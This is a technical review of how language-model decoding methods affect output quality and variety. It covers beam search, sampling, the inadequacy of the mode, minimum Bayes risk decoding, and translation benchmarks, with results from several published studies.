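*Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) selects the whole set of candidates together instead of group by group. It builds a matrix from the candidates' scores and similarities and looks for the set with the largest determinant. For two candidates with scores a and b and a similarity term c, the determinant is ab − c², so a pair loses value as its members become more alike. In translation, this produced more varied sets than ordinary beam search with little loss in BLEU. Diverse beam search remains the better-known remedy and is the one Wang and colleagues name in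 their 2026 survey.

### When beam candidates are more useful than samples

Random sampling often produces exact duplicates, while beam search candidates may be similar but are never identical. Duplicates matter when a program uses several answers to estimate how certain a model is. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) studied a common way of making this estimate, in which the program generates M alternatives to the model's answer and measures how much they disagree with it. More disagreement suggests that the answer is less reliable.

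The alternatives usually come from sampling. When Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten samples per trivia question from a small model, 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one if the answer was two to four tokens long. They replaced the samples with the candidates from a beam of width M and weighted each candidate b by its share of the beam's total probability:

estimated disagreement = Σ wᵢ × (1 − similarity of bᵢ to the answer), where wᵢ = p(bᵢ | x) / Σⱼ p(bⱼ | x)

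Suppose a model answers "Lyon" with probability 0.6, "Paris" with 0.2, "Nice" with 0.1 and other cities with 0.1. The true disagreement with "Lyon" is the total probability of the other answers, 0.4. A beam of 3 always finds the three named cities, which have a total probability of 0.9, and so estimates the disagreement as 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. Three random samples can only give estimates of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and their root-mean-square error is about 0.28. In 22% of cases, all three samples are "Lyon" and the model appears completely certain.

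Beam search has a small, constant error because it ignores answers outside its candidates, whereas sampling has a larger, random error. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that beam search is more accurate whenever its M candidates hold more than 1 − 1/(2√M) of the total probability, which is 84% for ten candidates. But their proof uses the largest possible sampling error, so this threshold doesn't guarantee that beam search is more accurate. If ten candidates hold 85% of the probability and all agree with the answer, while everything else disagrees, the beam search estimate is off by 0.15 and the typical sampling error is 0.11. A threshold of M/(M + 1), or 91% for ten candidates, would provide that guarantee.

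The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Fadeeva and colleagues tested six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on six sets of questions. Their measure is 0 if withholding the least certain answers works no better than withholding answers at random, and 1 if the worst answers are always withheld first. With the simple disagreement score, using beam candidates raised this measure for all six models, by 0.001 to 0.046. For Llama 3.1 8B, the measure rose from 0.505 to 0.543 before instruction tuning and from 0.379 to 0.417 after it.

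Beam search's advantage over sampling disappeared once answers reached about seven tokens. Longer samples are less often duplicates, and longer beam candidates are probably less informative. Changing a token in a one-word answer changes the answer, but in a long one it may change only the phrasing.

### The same reply to many messages

Early neural chat systems often answered "I don't know". In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a recurrent network on film subtitles and generated replies with a beam of 200. "I don't know." was the top reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name" and "How old are you?". For the last question, its average log-probability per token was −0.79, compared with −1.64 for "Twenty-five." Four stock phrases, including "Oh my god", made up 32% of the replies.

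The phrase "I don't know" appeared in 0.45% of the sentences in the training data, which is a lot for a single phrase in such varied data. A vague reply also fits almost any message, whereas the probability of replying with an age is divided among many possible ages.

To correct this, Li and colleagues scored replies by mutual information, which favours a reply that is more probable after this message than it is in general. For a message S and a reply T, the score is

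log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 as a reply to "How old are you?" and 0.01 as a reply across all messages, while "Twenty-five" has a probability of 0.005 as a reply to the question and 0.00005 across all messages. The usual score, which uses only the probability given the question, ranks "I don't know" first. The alternative score takes the log of that probability and subtracts λ times the log of the reply's probability across all messages. With λ = 0.5, "I don't know" scores −1.61 and "Twenty-five" scores −0.35, so the specific reply ranks first.

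They used this score in two ways, neither of which required a new training objective:

- **Anti-language model.** The search subtracts the general probability, p(T), as it writes the reply. This also penalises ordinary fluent English, so Li and colleagues applied it only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest.
- **Bidirectional.** By Bayes' theorem, the same score can take the form (1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T), leaving out a term that is the same for every reply. A second model estimates p(S | T), how well the reply predicts the message. It needs a complete reply, so the program first collects a long list with beam search and then reorders it.

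Both versions also included a reward for length. On Twitter conversations, the results were:

| Method | BLEU | Distinct words | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 200 | 4.31 | 2.3% | 10.7% |
| Greedy | 4.51 | 3.2% | 14.8% |
| Anti-language model | 4.86 | 3.3% | 17.5% |
| Bidirectional | 5.22 | 5.1% | 27.0% |

The last two columns give the number of distinct words and distinct word pairs, each as a share of all the words written. The bidirectional score more than doubled both shares compared with the beam of 200. On film dialogue, the anti-language model more than tripled the share of distinct words, from 0.56% to 1.84%.

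Greedy search produced more varied replies than the wide beam and scored slightly higher on BLEU, so searching more thoroughly made the replies duller. But most of the bidirectional method's gain in variety came from changing how replies were scored.

Near-identical candidates limit this method, because reordering them can't help if they are all bland. Li and colleagues suspected that this was why the bidirectional version improved less than the anti-language model on film dialogue, where the candidate lists stayed conservative.

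Human judges also preferred the bidirectional replies to those from greedy and beam search, although Li and colleagues had told them to favour specific replies. The BLEU test was biased in a similar way, because its conversations had been selected partly for interesting replies. Variety alone was not enough to please the judges, who preferred the bidirectional replies to those of an older phrase-based system even though 9.8% of the older system's words were distinct, almost twice the share for the bidirectional method.

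### A smaller vocabulary than people use

Machine captions are easy to compare with human ones because the standard datasets have five human captions for each picture. According to the survey *Automatic Description Generation from Images* (2016), only 47.0% of the captions from one leading model were unique. Vinyals and colleagues found many captions repeated from the training data, which also suggests a lack of variety.

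Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues (2017), in *Speaking the Same Language*, compared the effects of the search and the training. Their baseline model, trained in the usual way, described four different skiing photos as "a man riding skis down a snow covered slope". They then trained a second model adversarially, alongside a network that classified captions as human or machine-written. The captioning model learned to produce captions that this network classified as human. The network received five captions of a picture at a time, so it could detect a lack of variety.

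They collected five captions for each of 5,000 test pictures. Novel captions are those that do not appear in the training data.

| Training | Decoding method | Different words | Novel captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Beam of 5 | 1,085 | 44.3% |
| Standard | Sampling | 1,460 | 55.2% |
| Adversarial | Beam of 5 | 2,176 | 72.5% |
| Adversarial | Sampling | 2,671 | 79.8% |
| Human captions | – | 7,253 | 95.1% |

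With standard training, switching from beam search to sampling added 375 words to the model's vocabulary. Changing the training while keeping beam search added 1,091, so training mattered more in this experiment. Even with both changes, the model's vocabulary was little more than a third the size of the human vocabulary.

The comparison probably understates the effect of the search, because Shetty and colleagues sampled from sharpened probabilities, equivalent to a temperature of one third. Suppose people call a certain kind of figure "a man" 90% of the time and "an elderly man" 10% of the time, and a model has learned these frequencies exactly. Greedy search never writes "elderly". Sampling writes it in one caption out of 10 at a temperature of 1, but in only about one out of 730 at a temperature of one third. So a search for the most probable text can remove rare words that the model has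 learned to use correctly.

When both models used beam search, human judges found the adversarially trained model's captions more accurate than the baseline's for 36.9% of pictures and less accurate for 34.8%. But adversarial training lowered METEOR, an automatic score based on word overlap, from 0.272 to 0.239. Rarer words are less likely to match a reference caption, so systems get higher scores on such measures by using common ones. When the second network evaluated only one caption at a time, variety fell below the baseline's, because the model could score well with that network by producing a single good caption per picture.

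*Measuring the Diversity of Automatic Image Descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018) made a wider comparison of nine captioning systems. The seven with standard training used between 598 and 1,334 different words on the same pictures, and the two adversarial systems used 1,922 and 2,611. People used about 9,200, counting one caption per picture.

For most of the systems with standard training, 39% to 60% of captions were novel, compared with 95% for people. One system reached 90.5% but used only 953 different words, so a system can write new sentences just by recombining a small set of common words.

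Van Miltenburg and colleagues also took the words that occurred in both the training and test captions and counted how many each system used. The standard systems used 5% to 10% of them, and the adversarial systems used 15% to 20%. The adversarial systems' extra words were mostly common. For the rarest 40% of words, they did no better than the standard systems, and no system ever wrote "elderly" or "toast".

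All nine systems did much better on essential words, the ones that all five people had used for a picture. The systems included 65% to 80% of these words, and adversarial training made no clear difference here. They mostly captured what everyone mentions and missed the details that only one person would describe.

### More variety usually costs quality

If the search removes variety, sampling should restore it, but the extra variety lowers quality. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured this tradeoff in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, using a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. The model received the first 20 words of a text and wrote 30 more tokens, using temperature, top-k or nucleus sampling at several strengths. People made over 38,000 paired comparisons of almost 10,000 outputs.

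They measured variety by entropy, calculated over whole outputs instead of next tokens. It is zero for greedy search, which always returns the same text. Quality (Q) was the average human judgement. The best method for a task is then the one that maximises

Q + λ × entropy

where λ is large for conversation, which needs variety, and close to zero for translation.

Unrestricted sampling gave the most varied text and the worst ratings, and ratings improved as variety fell. Over a wide range of entropy levels, the three methods were about equally good when compared at the same level. Nucleus sampling was better than the others only when variety was low. When one sampling method appears better than another, much of the difference may therefore come from settings that allow different amounts of variety.

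The most probable text lacked variety and was not the best either. In a separate test, 146 people rated 100 outputs across a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, or an average probability of about 0.14 per token for 30 tokens, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues called this the likelihood trap. Outputs above that point tended to be repetitive. They made up less than 0.5% of random samples, but a search for the most probable text favors them.

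Zhang and colleagues tried to use this result by favouring outputs with a higher total probability and discarding any in the trap. The method did worse than all the ordinary sampling methods. One reason may be that a single cut-off doesn't suit every prompt. Another is that total probability misses something people care about. Among outputs of equal total probability, people preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to those from unrestricted sampling.

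Wiher and colleagues found a clear trade-off between quality and variety in only some of the tasks they tested. Greedy and beam search generally did better where the input largely determines the output, as in translation, while sampling did better for stories.

### Similar answers from chat models that sample

Most chat models sample their answers, but the answers still don't vary much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as writing a metaphor about time. Each model answered every request 50 times, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1.

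A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The closer two lists were, the higher their similarity, up to 1 for lists that match. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

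Jiang and colleagues then raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p sampling, which keeps text coherent at high temperatures by dropping every token less than a tenth as probable as the top one. The answers became somewhat more varied, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Greedy and beam search can't be the cause here. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may share training data or be trained on each other's output, but companies publish too little about their training for anyone to test this.

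These similarity figures are hard to interpret without a fair comparison. Random pairs of answers had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of these pairs combined answers to different requests. Two people describing the same phone case would also write similar texts. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) mainly object that much of the measured similarity arises because the answers respond to the same prompt, although some remains after they allow for this. They also reject the original paper's best-known example, in which metaphors about time appeared to fall into just two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", because several kinds of analysis contradicted that grouping.

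Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real, but they found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. The models can therefore write a wider range of answers than they give to a plain request.

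## Is the fault in the search, the model or the goal?

The fault lies partly in the model and partly in the goal of finding the most probable output, and the balance depends on the task. Models give some bad outputs too much probability, and better training reduces this. But when an input has many good outputs, each can have such a low probability that a rare mistake is more probable than any of them, even if the model has learned its data perfectly. In translation, the results are often better when the search misses the most probable output, and researchers disagree about why the outputs that narrow beams find instead are good.

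### Would a better model have a good mode?

Empty outputs are the clearest evidence that the fault is in the model. Shi and colleagues' training data contained none, so a perfect model of that data would have given the empty output a probability of zero. Their model instead gave it the highest probability of any output for about half of the sentences. Training on full answers and replacing softmax with entmax both made the problem rarer, which shows that it depends partly on how the model learns.

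He et al. found that, for most sentences, the human translation was less probable than the output of a beam of 5, even when the model had been trained on that translation. Even a perfect model could produce this result, so it isn't clear evidence of a model error. A sentence has many possible translations, and the one a human wrote will rarely be the mode, the most probable output.

Ott and colleagues' argument about copied source sentences, that a model can match its data and still have a bad mode, also applies to other mistakes in the data. Yoshida and colleagues worked out how rare such mistakes can be. Suppose an input has N equally good outputs. In a share ε of the training examples, one of ten bad outputs takes the place of a good one, each equally often. A perfect model then gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. The bad outputs are more probable when

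ε > 10 / (N + 10)

For a short sentence with 20 good translations, a third of the training examples would have to be bad for the model's mode, its most probable output, to be bad. For the abstract of a scientific paper, Yoshida and colleagues suppose 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, and the required fraction falls to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. One bad example in a trillion would then be far more than enough to make the mode bad, although only one in a trillion random samples from the same model would be bad.

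The same arithmetic applies if the unwanted probability comes from model errors, such as empty outputs, rather than from the data. Better training therefore produces good modes only if it makes each such error less probable than the most probable good output.

### Excluding the bad outputs

If a few bad outputs hide many good ones, a search that excludes the bad ones should find good text. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable output of a given length. Their Chinese–English translation model had an empty mode for 57.7% of sentences, close to the 51.8% that Stahlberg and Byrne found for English–German. One of the sentences reports that a bombing in Thailand killed four people:

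| Required length | Log-probability | Most probable output |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.91 | (empty) |
| 4 tokens | −9.22 | Four people died |
| 8 tokens | −10.37 | In Thailand, four people died. |
| 12 tokens | −9.60 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. |

The 12-token translation is more probable than the 8-token one and contains more of the source. A story-writing model, whose most probable output was empty for 28.7% of inputs, gave similar results. But exact search at a fixed length is so slow that the experiments stopped at 12 tokens.

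For longer outputs they used a modified beam search, which ranks each hypothesis by

log p(y₁, …, y_t | x) + log q(a | y₁, …, y_t)

Here a is a property the finished output should have, such as a certain length, and q is a small network's estimate of the chance that it will. By Bayes' theorem, the sum ranks hypotheses by their probability among outputs with that property. Yoshida and colleagues compared this guided search with a cruder method that bans the end symbol until the output reaches the right length and then forces it. With a beam of 5 and the human translation's length as the target, the guided search found the more probable output for 62.5% of sentences and the cruder method for 26.4%. The guided search also scored higher on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality (63.9 against 59.9), and almost the same on BLEU. Among outputs of the right length, the more probable ones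 tended to be better.

In practice, however, the length of the human translation is unknown, and length is only one of the problems. The mode of the language model LLaMA often repeated the prompt. For 46 of 1,000 prompts, the mode of its instruction-tuned version, Alpaca, was a placeholder meaning "no output". Yoshida and colleagues therefore trained q to recognise answers that a separate reward model scored highly, and used q to guide LLaMA's beam search. People preferred the guided answers in 55.0% of comparisons and the ordinary ones in 30.5%.

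This second experiment is weaker evidence for the mode. Only 18% of the answers in q's training data counted as good, so q steered the search towards high-quality answers rather than just excluding a few bad ones. The results must therefore be partly due to the reward model.

### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

The argument against the goal holds even without noise or errors. Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, at 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, so the chance of getting exactly 60 heads is about 8%. The chance of getting between 50 and 70 heads is about 97%.

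The mode is therefore unlike nearly every sequence the coin produces. Greedy search and beam search of any width would both return 100 heads. There is no search error in this, and no model error if the model's probabilities match the coin's. So if 100 heads is a bad answer, the fault must lie in the goal of finding the most probable sequence.

A run of 100 heads is a very poor answer if the goal is to show how the coin behaves, but it is the best answer if the goal is to match as many of the next 100 flips as possible. It will match 60 of them on average, while a run with 60 heads and 40 tails will match only 52.

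Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, makes the argument with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. In 100 flips, the all-heads run would turn up about once in 38,000 attempts. An example from Yoshida and colleagues uses the same arithmetic to support the opposite conclusion. Suppose a model has learned to write 100-word stories from data in which one word in ten is misspelled. Its random samples contain ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none, yet its mode has none. Here the rare output is the one a reader wants, so rarity alone doesn't make the mode bad.

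### What samples reveal about a translation model

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued against the goal of finding the most probable translation, the mode. Many papers had concluded that neural models are biased towards short output, but most had examined only beam search output. Eikema and Aziz pointed out that a short mode doesn't imply that the model underestimates length on average.

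Eikema and Aziz (2020) trained models without label smoothing to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. For sentences held out of training, they compared human translations, random samples from the models and beam search output. The samples were about as long as the human translations, while beam search output was usually shorter. They also compared how often words and word pairs occurred. On nearly every measure, beam search output resembled the training data least. They did not test the mode itself, which is the translation the model gives the highest probability.

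Eikema and Aziz then drew 1,000 samples for each sentence of separate test sets. For translation between German and English, the distinct translations in those samples covered only 7% to 9% of the total probability on average. For Nepali and Sinhala, they covered less than 1%. For more than half of the German and English sentences, the beam search output was not among the samples. The samples included an empty output for 3% to 33% of sentences, depending on the language pair, and usually only once. The model's tendency to stop immediately, which makes its mode a poor translation, therefore affects very few of its samples.

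A single sample was nevertheless a worse translation than the beam search output. From German into English, samples averaged 26.6 on METEOR and beam search scored 39.4. Like the misspelled stories, a sample can have the right length and the usual mix of words and still contain mistakes. A perfect model's samples would be as good as human translations, so part of this gap probably reflects errors in the model. Part of it may also arise because METEOR gives lower scores to good translations whose wording differs from the reference.

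In *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* (2024), a position paper, Eikema argues that probability spreads so thinly because a model has to generalise to inputs it has never seen, and that this leads to bad modes. He thinks good modes are possible but should not be expected. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis that discusses the work of Eikema and Aziz, agrees that critics should judge the whole distribution, but looks for ways to use the search for probable text despite the bad modes.

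### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Eikema and Aziz's alternative is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which researchers had already used in speech recognition and statistical translation. It chooses the output that agrees best, on average, with everything else the model might write. Their version works as follows:

1. Draw a number of random samples S for the input. Eikema and Aziz drew 30.
2. Take one sample as the candidate and treat all the samples as if they were human reference translations.
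3. Score the candidate against each of them with a similarity measure, such as METEOR, and average the scores.
4. Do the same for every other sample, and return the candidate with the highest average.

As a formula, the method returns the candidate h that maximises

(1/S) × Σ similarity(yₛ, h)

where y₁ to y_S are the samples. With 30 samples, this takes 900 comparisons.

Suppose a model gives the empty output a probability of 0.12 and each of ten good translations 0.088. The empty output is then the mode. Suppose also that any two different good translations have a similarity of 0.6, that every output has a similarity of 1 to itself, and that the empty output has a similarity of 0 to all the others. With many samples, a good translation's average similarity to the samples approaches 0.088 + 9 × 0.088 × 0.6, or about 0.56. The empty output's average approaches 0.12, so the method rejects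 it.

Searching for the mode is the special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding in which similarity is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for all others. In the coin example, the best answer is 100 heads if similarity is the number of matching flips, but any run with 60 heads if similarity is how close two runs are in their total number of heads. Minimum Bayes risk decoding thus requires someone to define similarity, whereas in searching for the mode the definition is implicit. *Harnessing LM Uncertainty for Decision Making* (Aziz and Eikema, 2025) describes the model as supplying predictions about what is possible, not about what ought to be.

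The table gives METEOR scores on the test sets. "Best of 30" is the sample, out of 30, that is closest to the human translation. A real system couldn't identify that sample because it would have no human translation to compare against.

| Translation | Beam search | One sample | Minimum Bayes risk | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 34.9 | 20.5 | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| German–English | 39.4 | 26.6 | 37.3 | 41.0 |
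| English–Nepali | 31.3 | 30.6 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Nepali–English | 17.2 | 12.8 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| English–Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| Sinhala–English | 18.4 | 13.7 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Minimum Bayes risk decoding was far better than a single sample, but it beat beam search only when translating from English into Nepali and Sinhala. The comparison also favours minimum Bayes risk decoding, because the same metric, METEOR, was used both to select and to grade the translations. He and colleagues cite later work with the same problem. In that work, the method beat beam search when COMET was used for both selection and grading, but beam search remained ahead for large models when BLEU was used for grading.

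Wiher and colleagues selected outputs with one similarity measure, BEER, and graded them with others. The method came close to beam search in translation, scoring 40.8 BLEU against 41.2 from German into English. In summarisation, people rated its output 3.7 on an eight-point scale, compared with 5.2 for beam search with a beam of 5. In dialogue, the ratings were 3.8 and 4.5. These results support using more of the model's distribution in translation, but they don't show that doing so is better in general.

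### Do search errors help?

If the mode is bad, missing it can be an advantage, but that doesn't explain why beam search ends up with good text instead of some other bad text. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister and colleagues looked for a goal that beam search achieves exactly. They measured the information in a token as u = −log p, so an improbable token carries a lot of information. They then added a penalty, or regulariser, to the usual goal:

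log p(y | x) − λ × Σ (u_t − lowest possible u_t)²

The difference in brackets is Cohen and Beck's discrepancy gap, which measures how much less probable the chosen token is than the most probable one. With λ = 0, the best output is the mode. Meister and colleagues proved that, as λ grows without limit, the best output becomes the one greedy search finds. A similar penalty on a set of k outputs gives the result of beam search.

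Even a small λ can remove an empty mode. In the earlier example of a 20-token translation, the empty output scored −3.91 and the translation −4.46, so the empty output won. The empty output's gap is 3.69, or 13.6 when squared, so λ = 0.05 lowers its score by 0.68 to −4.59. If every token in the translation was the model's top choice, its score stays at −4.46 and it now wins.

Meister and colleagues connected the penalty to uniform information density, the idea from cognitive science that speakers who can choose between several wordings prefer the one that spreads information most evenly. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", the word "that" is optional. Without it, "you" both signals a new clause and begins its content, so it carries more information. Beam search rarely keeps a very improbable token, so it tends to avoid such peaks in information, including the empty output, which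 has all its information in a single token.

They ran exact search on translation models with different values of λ. As λ increased, the information became more evenly spread and BLEU rose until it approached the score of the best beam width. They also added penalties to beam search. On 1,000 English–French sentences, ordinary beam search fell from 36.4 BLEU at a width of 5 to 14.7 at a width of 500, but with the best penalty it still scored 36.4 at a width of 500.

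These experiments confirm that penalising improbable choices keeps a thorough search from harming the output, but the evidence for evenness is weaker. The penalty in the proof measures departure from greedy search, so making it unlimited naturally leads back to greedy search. Meister and colleagues also tried direct measures of evenness, such as the variance of the information across tokens, and these worked worst. The more successful penalties also punished improbable tokens regardless of evenness. Cohen and Beck attribute the harm to improbable openings, and their explanation would also predict that such penalties help.

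Jinnai, Morimura and Honda (2023), in *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation*, tested a version of beam search that adds to each hypothesis the log-probability of its best continuation over the next few tokens. Looking two tokens ahead gave the best BLEU scores overall, although it spread information less evenly across the text than ordinary beam search did. Looking three tokens ahead found still more probable text but improved BLEU less. They suggest that quality depends on a balance between probability and evenness. The test covered only 100 sentences, because looking two tokens ahead with a beam of 5 took 54 seconds per sentence, against 2 seconds for ordinary beam search.

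Repetitive text is also a problem for the theory. If every token in a loop has a probability of 0.99, each carries about 0.01 units of information, so the text is almost perfectly even but still worthless. Meister and colleagues restrict their claim to outputs that say roughly the same thing, which is reasonable for translations of one sentence but not for stories. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) found that people judge sentences with uneven information less acceptable, but noted that it is unclear how to measure evenness, or whether to measure it within a sentence or across a language.

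### How many good outputs a task allows

Felix Stahlberg, Ilia Kulikov and Shankar Kumar tested whether the number of good outputs decides how well the mode works. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, their comparison of translation with grammar correction, they measured a sentence's uncertainty by how much human answers to it differ:

u = average edit distance between two human answers / average length of the answers

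The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one answer into the other. If three 20-token answers differ from each other by 4, 6 and 8 edits, the average distance is 6 and u is 0.3. On this measure, translation was clearly more uncertain than grammar correction, and the search behaved very differently:

| | Translation | Grammar correction |
|---|---|---|
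| Quality as the beam widens | Best at a width of 4, then falls sharply | Level after a width of 10 |
| Sentences where beam search misses the mode | Over 20%, even at a width of 500 | None at widths above 10 |
| Sentences where exact search needs at most 1,000 runs of the network | About half | Nearly all |

In grammar correction, the most probable output had an average probability of 40%. A beam of 10 contained more than half of the total probability for about three-quarters of the sentences in one test set. In translation, even a beam of 1,000 rarely contained that much. The coin argument, that the most probable output can be atypical, is much weaker when one output has 40% of the probability, because that output is then also typical.

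The pattern also appeared within each task. In translation, the 100 best outputs held less of the probability when the sentence was more uncertain, with a rank correlation of −0.53. Greedy search also made more errors on more uncertain sentences, but that correlation was only 0.24. Longer sentences are more uncertain, which explains part of this, though Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar saw the same trend among sentences of similar length.

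Grammar correction and translation may differ in more than uncertainty. A corrected sentence repeats most of its source, so copying the source is nearly right in grammar correction but useless in translation. Source length is also a better guide to the right output length in grammar correction. Both differences make the usual bad modes less likely or less harmful there, regardless of how many good answers exist.

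### When does higher probability mean better text?

Wiher and colleagues compared probability with quality in five kinds of task. More probable outputs tended to be better in translation and summarisation but worse in story writing. People rated summaries from beam search higher than human-written ones, but they nearly always ranked the best story from greedy and beam search below the worst from sampling. Repetition explains much of the poor result for stories. With the larger of two GPT-2 models, 98% of greedy stories and 91% of those from a beam of 5 ended in repetition. In every other task, fewer than 1% of outputs did.

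In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) proposed a single rule for such cases, that text seems human when its total information is close to the entropy, which is the average for the model's random samples. For 100 flips of the 60% coin, the entropy is 67.3 and the standard deviation is about 2. The all-heads run has only 51.1 units of information, about eight standard deviations below the entropy. Unlike evenness, this rule also excludes loops, because they contain too little information for their length.

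They tested the rule on stories and news summaries. For each input, they estimated the model's entropy from 100 samples, and five people rated each of 200 outputs per decoding method. The information content of human texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated machine texts usually had much less information. Texts with information content within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated significantly higher than the rest.

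However, a text can be near the entropy and still be bad. Unrestricted samples are near it on average by definition, yet people in Wiher and colleagues' study gave summaries generated this way only 1.8 points out of 8. The rule is more useful as a warning against text that is too predictable than as a goal for a decoding method.

Models tuned on human preferences complicate the picture further. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from a standard description of such tuning:

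log p₊(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − constant

Here p is the model before tuning, p₊ the model after it, r the reward for an answer, and β a setting that limits how much tuning changes the model. The average of the left side hardly varies between large sets of samples from the tuned model, just as the share of heads hardly varies between long runs of coin flips. If one set of answers has a higher average reward than another, it must therefore have a lower average probability under the original model. Tan and colleagues found this trade-off in openly available models too. It holds for averages over large sets, but they found that probability and reward can be related differently among individual answers.

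## Where are greedy and beam search still used, and what has replaced them elsewhere?

Beam search is still common in translation, and greedy search in tests of language models. Chat services mostly sample, which takes less computation than beam search and produces better stories and articles. When researchers have more computation available, they often generate many complete outputs and choose one by majority vote or with a trained quality metric. Small rounding differences can change greedy search's output from one run to the next, even though the method is deterministic in principle.

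### Translation

Many translation systems are now language models trained further on translations. They can sample, as chat models do, or use beam search, as older translation systems did. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Beyond Decoder-only*, using a beam of 5 for beam search and a temperature of 0.7 for sampling, with top-k (k = 50) and nucleus (p = 0.8) sampling combined.

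They tested three translation systems. TowerInstruct-7B is a language model tuned for translation, and Llama3-8B-SFT is a version of Llama 3 that they trained on their own translation data. In LaMaTE, their own design, Llama 3 processes the source sentence and a much smaller network generates the translation. The table gives average COMET scores, multiplied by 100, for three language directions into English and four out of English.

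| Model | Decoding method | Into English | Out of English | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct-7B | Beam of 5 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 114 |
| TowerInstruct-7B | Sampling | 82.4 | 79.9 | 167 |
| Llama3-8B-SFT | Beam of 5 | 80.8 | 82.9 | 123 |
| Llama3-8B-SFT | Sampling | 80.2 | 81.5 | 151 |
| LaMaTE | Beam of 5 | 81.5 | – | 296 |
| LaMaTE | Sampling | 80.4 | – | 379 |

(These averages come from the scores for single directions, because several of the printed averages don't match them. The table leaves out LaMaTE's scores out of English because the paper prints the same four numbers for both methods, apparently by mistake.)

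Beam search scored higher in 16 of the 17 remaining comparisons, usually by about a point or less, while sampling produced 23% to 46% more tokens per second. The largest gap was in TowerInstruct's translations into Czech, the language it handled worst, where beam search scored 78.9 and sampling scored 69.0. Without Czech, the average gap between the two methods in TowerInstruct's translations from English falls from 3.4 points to 1.3. Luo and colleagues used beam search for the rest of their experiments.

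They did not test greedy search, so their results can't be used to separate the benefit of a beam from the benefit of avoiding random choices. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested it in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*. With Llama 2 7B translating from German into English, greedy search scored 28.8 BLEU, beam search 30.1 and nucleus sampling 22.7. Most of the gap between beam search and nucleus sampling therefore comes from random sampling. Beam search scored 0.7 to 1.4 points higher than greedy search in three translation directions and 0.65 lower from English into Chinese.

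Wiher and colleagues found the same order with an older model built only for translation. The model scored 41.0 BLEU on German-to-English translation with a beam of 5, 40.1 with greedy search, 29.4 with nucleus sampling and 17.4 with unrestricted sampling.

A beam of 5 is still common practice, according to Hirak and colleagues. Besides NLLB-200, they tested Tower+, a 9-billion-parameter language model with extra training for translation in 22 languages. Widening its beam from 1 to 7 raised the probability of the output more for other languages than for those 22. Together with TowerInstruct's Czech scores, this suggests that the decoding method matters most in the languages where a model is weakest.

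### Choosing among several translations

The computation that a beam needs could instead go into several complete translations. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *Ladders in Chaos*, studied a widely used method of this kind:

1. Sample N translations of the same text independently, at a temperature of 1.
2. Score each one with CometKiwi-XL, a trained metric that compares a translation with its source and needs no human reference.
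3. Return the translation with the highest score.

They compared this with a sequential version, in which the prompt includes the model's earlier attempts and the request "Please translate again for a better version." They then used the metric to choose among all the attempts. The tests covered 960 English passages and six target languages, with two Qwen3 models and GPT-4o-mini.

With only two candidates, both versions clearly beat a single translation, and the gains began to level off at around 30 candidates. The later gains depended on the metric. When Wu and colleagues instead took the model's latest attempt, quality rose for two or three rounds, levelled off after about five and sometimes fell.

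Human annotators also preferred the best of 30 sequential attempts to the model's first attempt, on accuracy, fluency and style. When they compared sequential and independent sampling with 30 candidates each, they found the sequential translations more fluent and the independent ones more accurate. Wu and colleagues suspect that the source text has less influence as earlier translations accumulate in the prompt.

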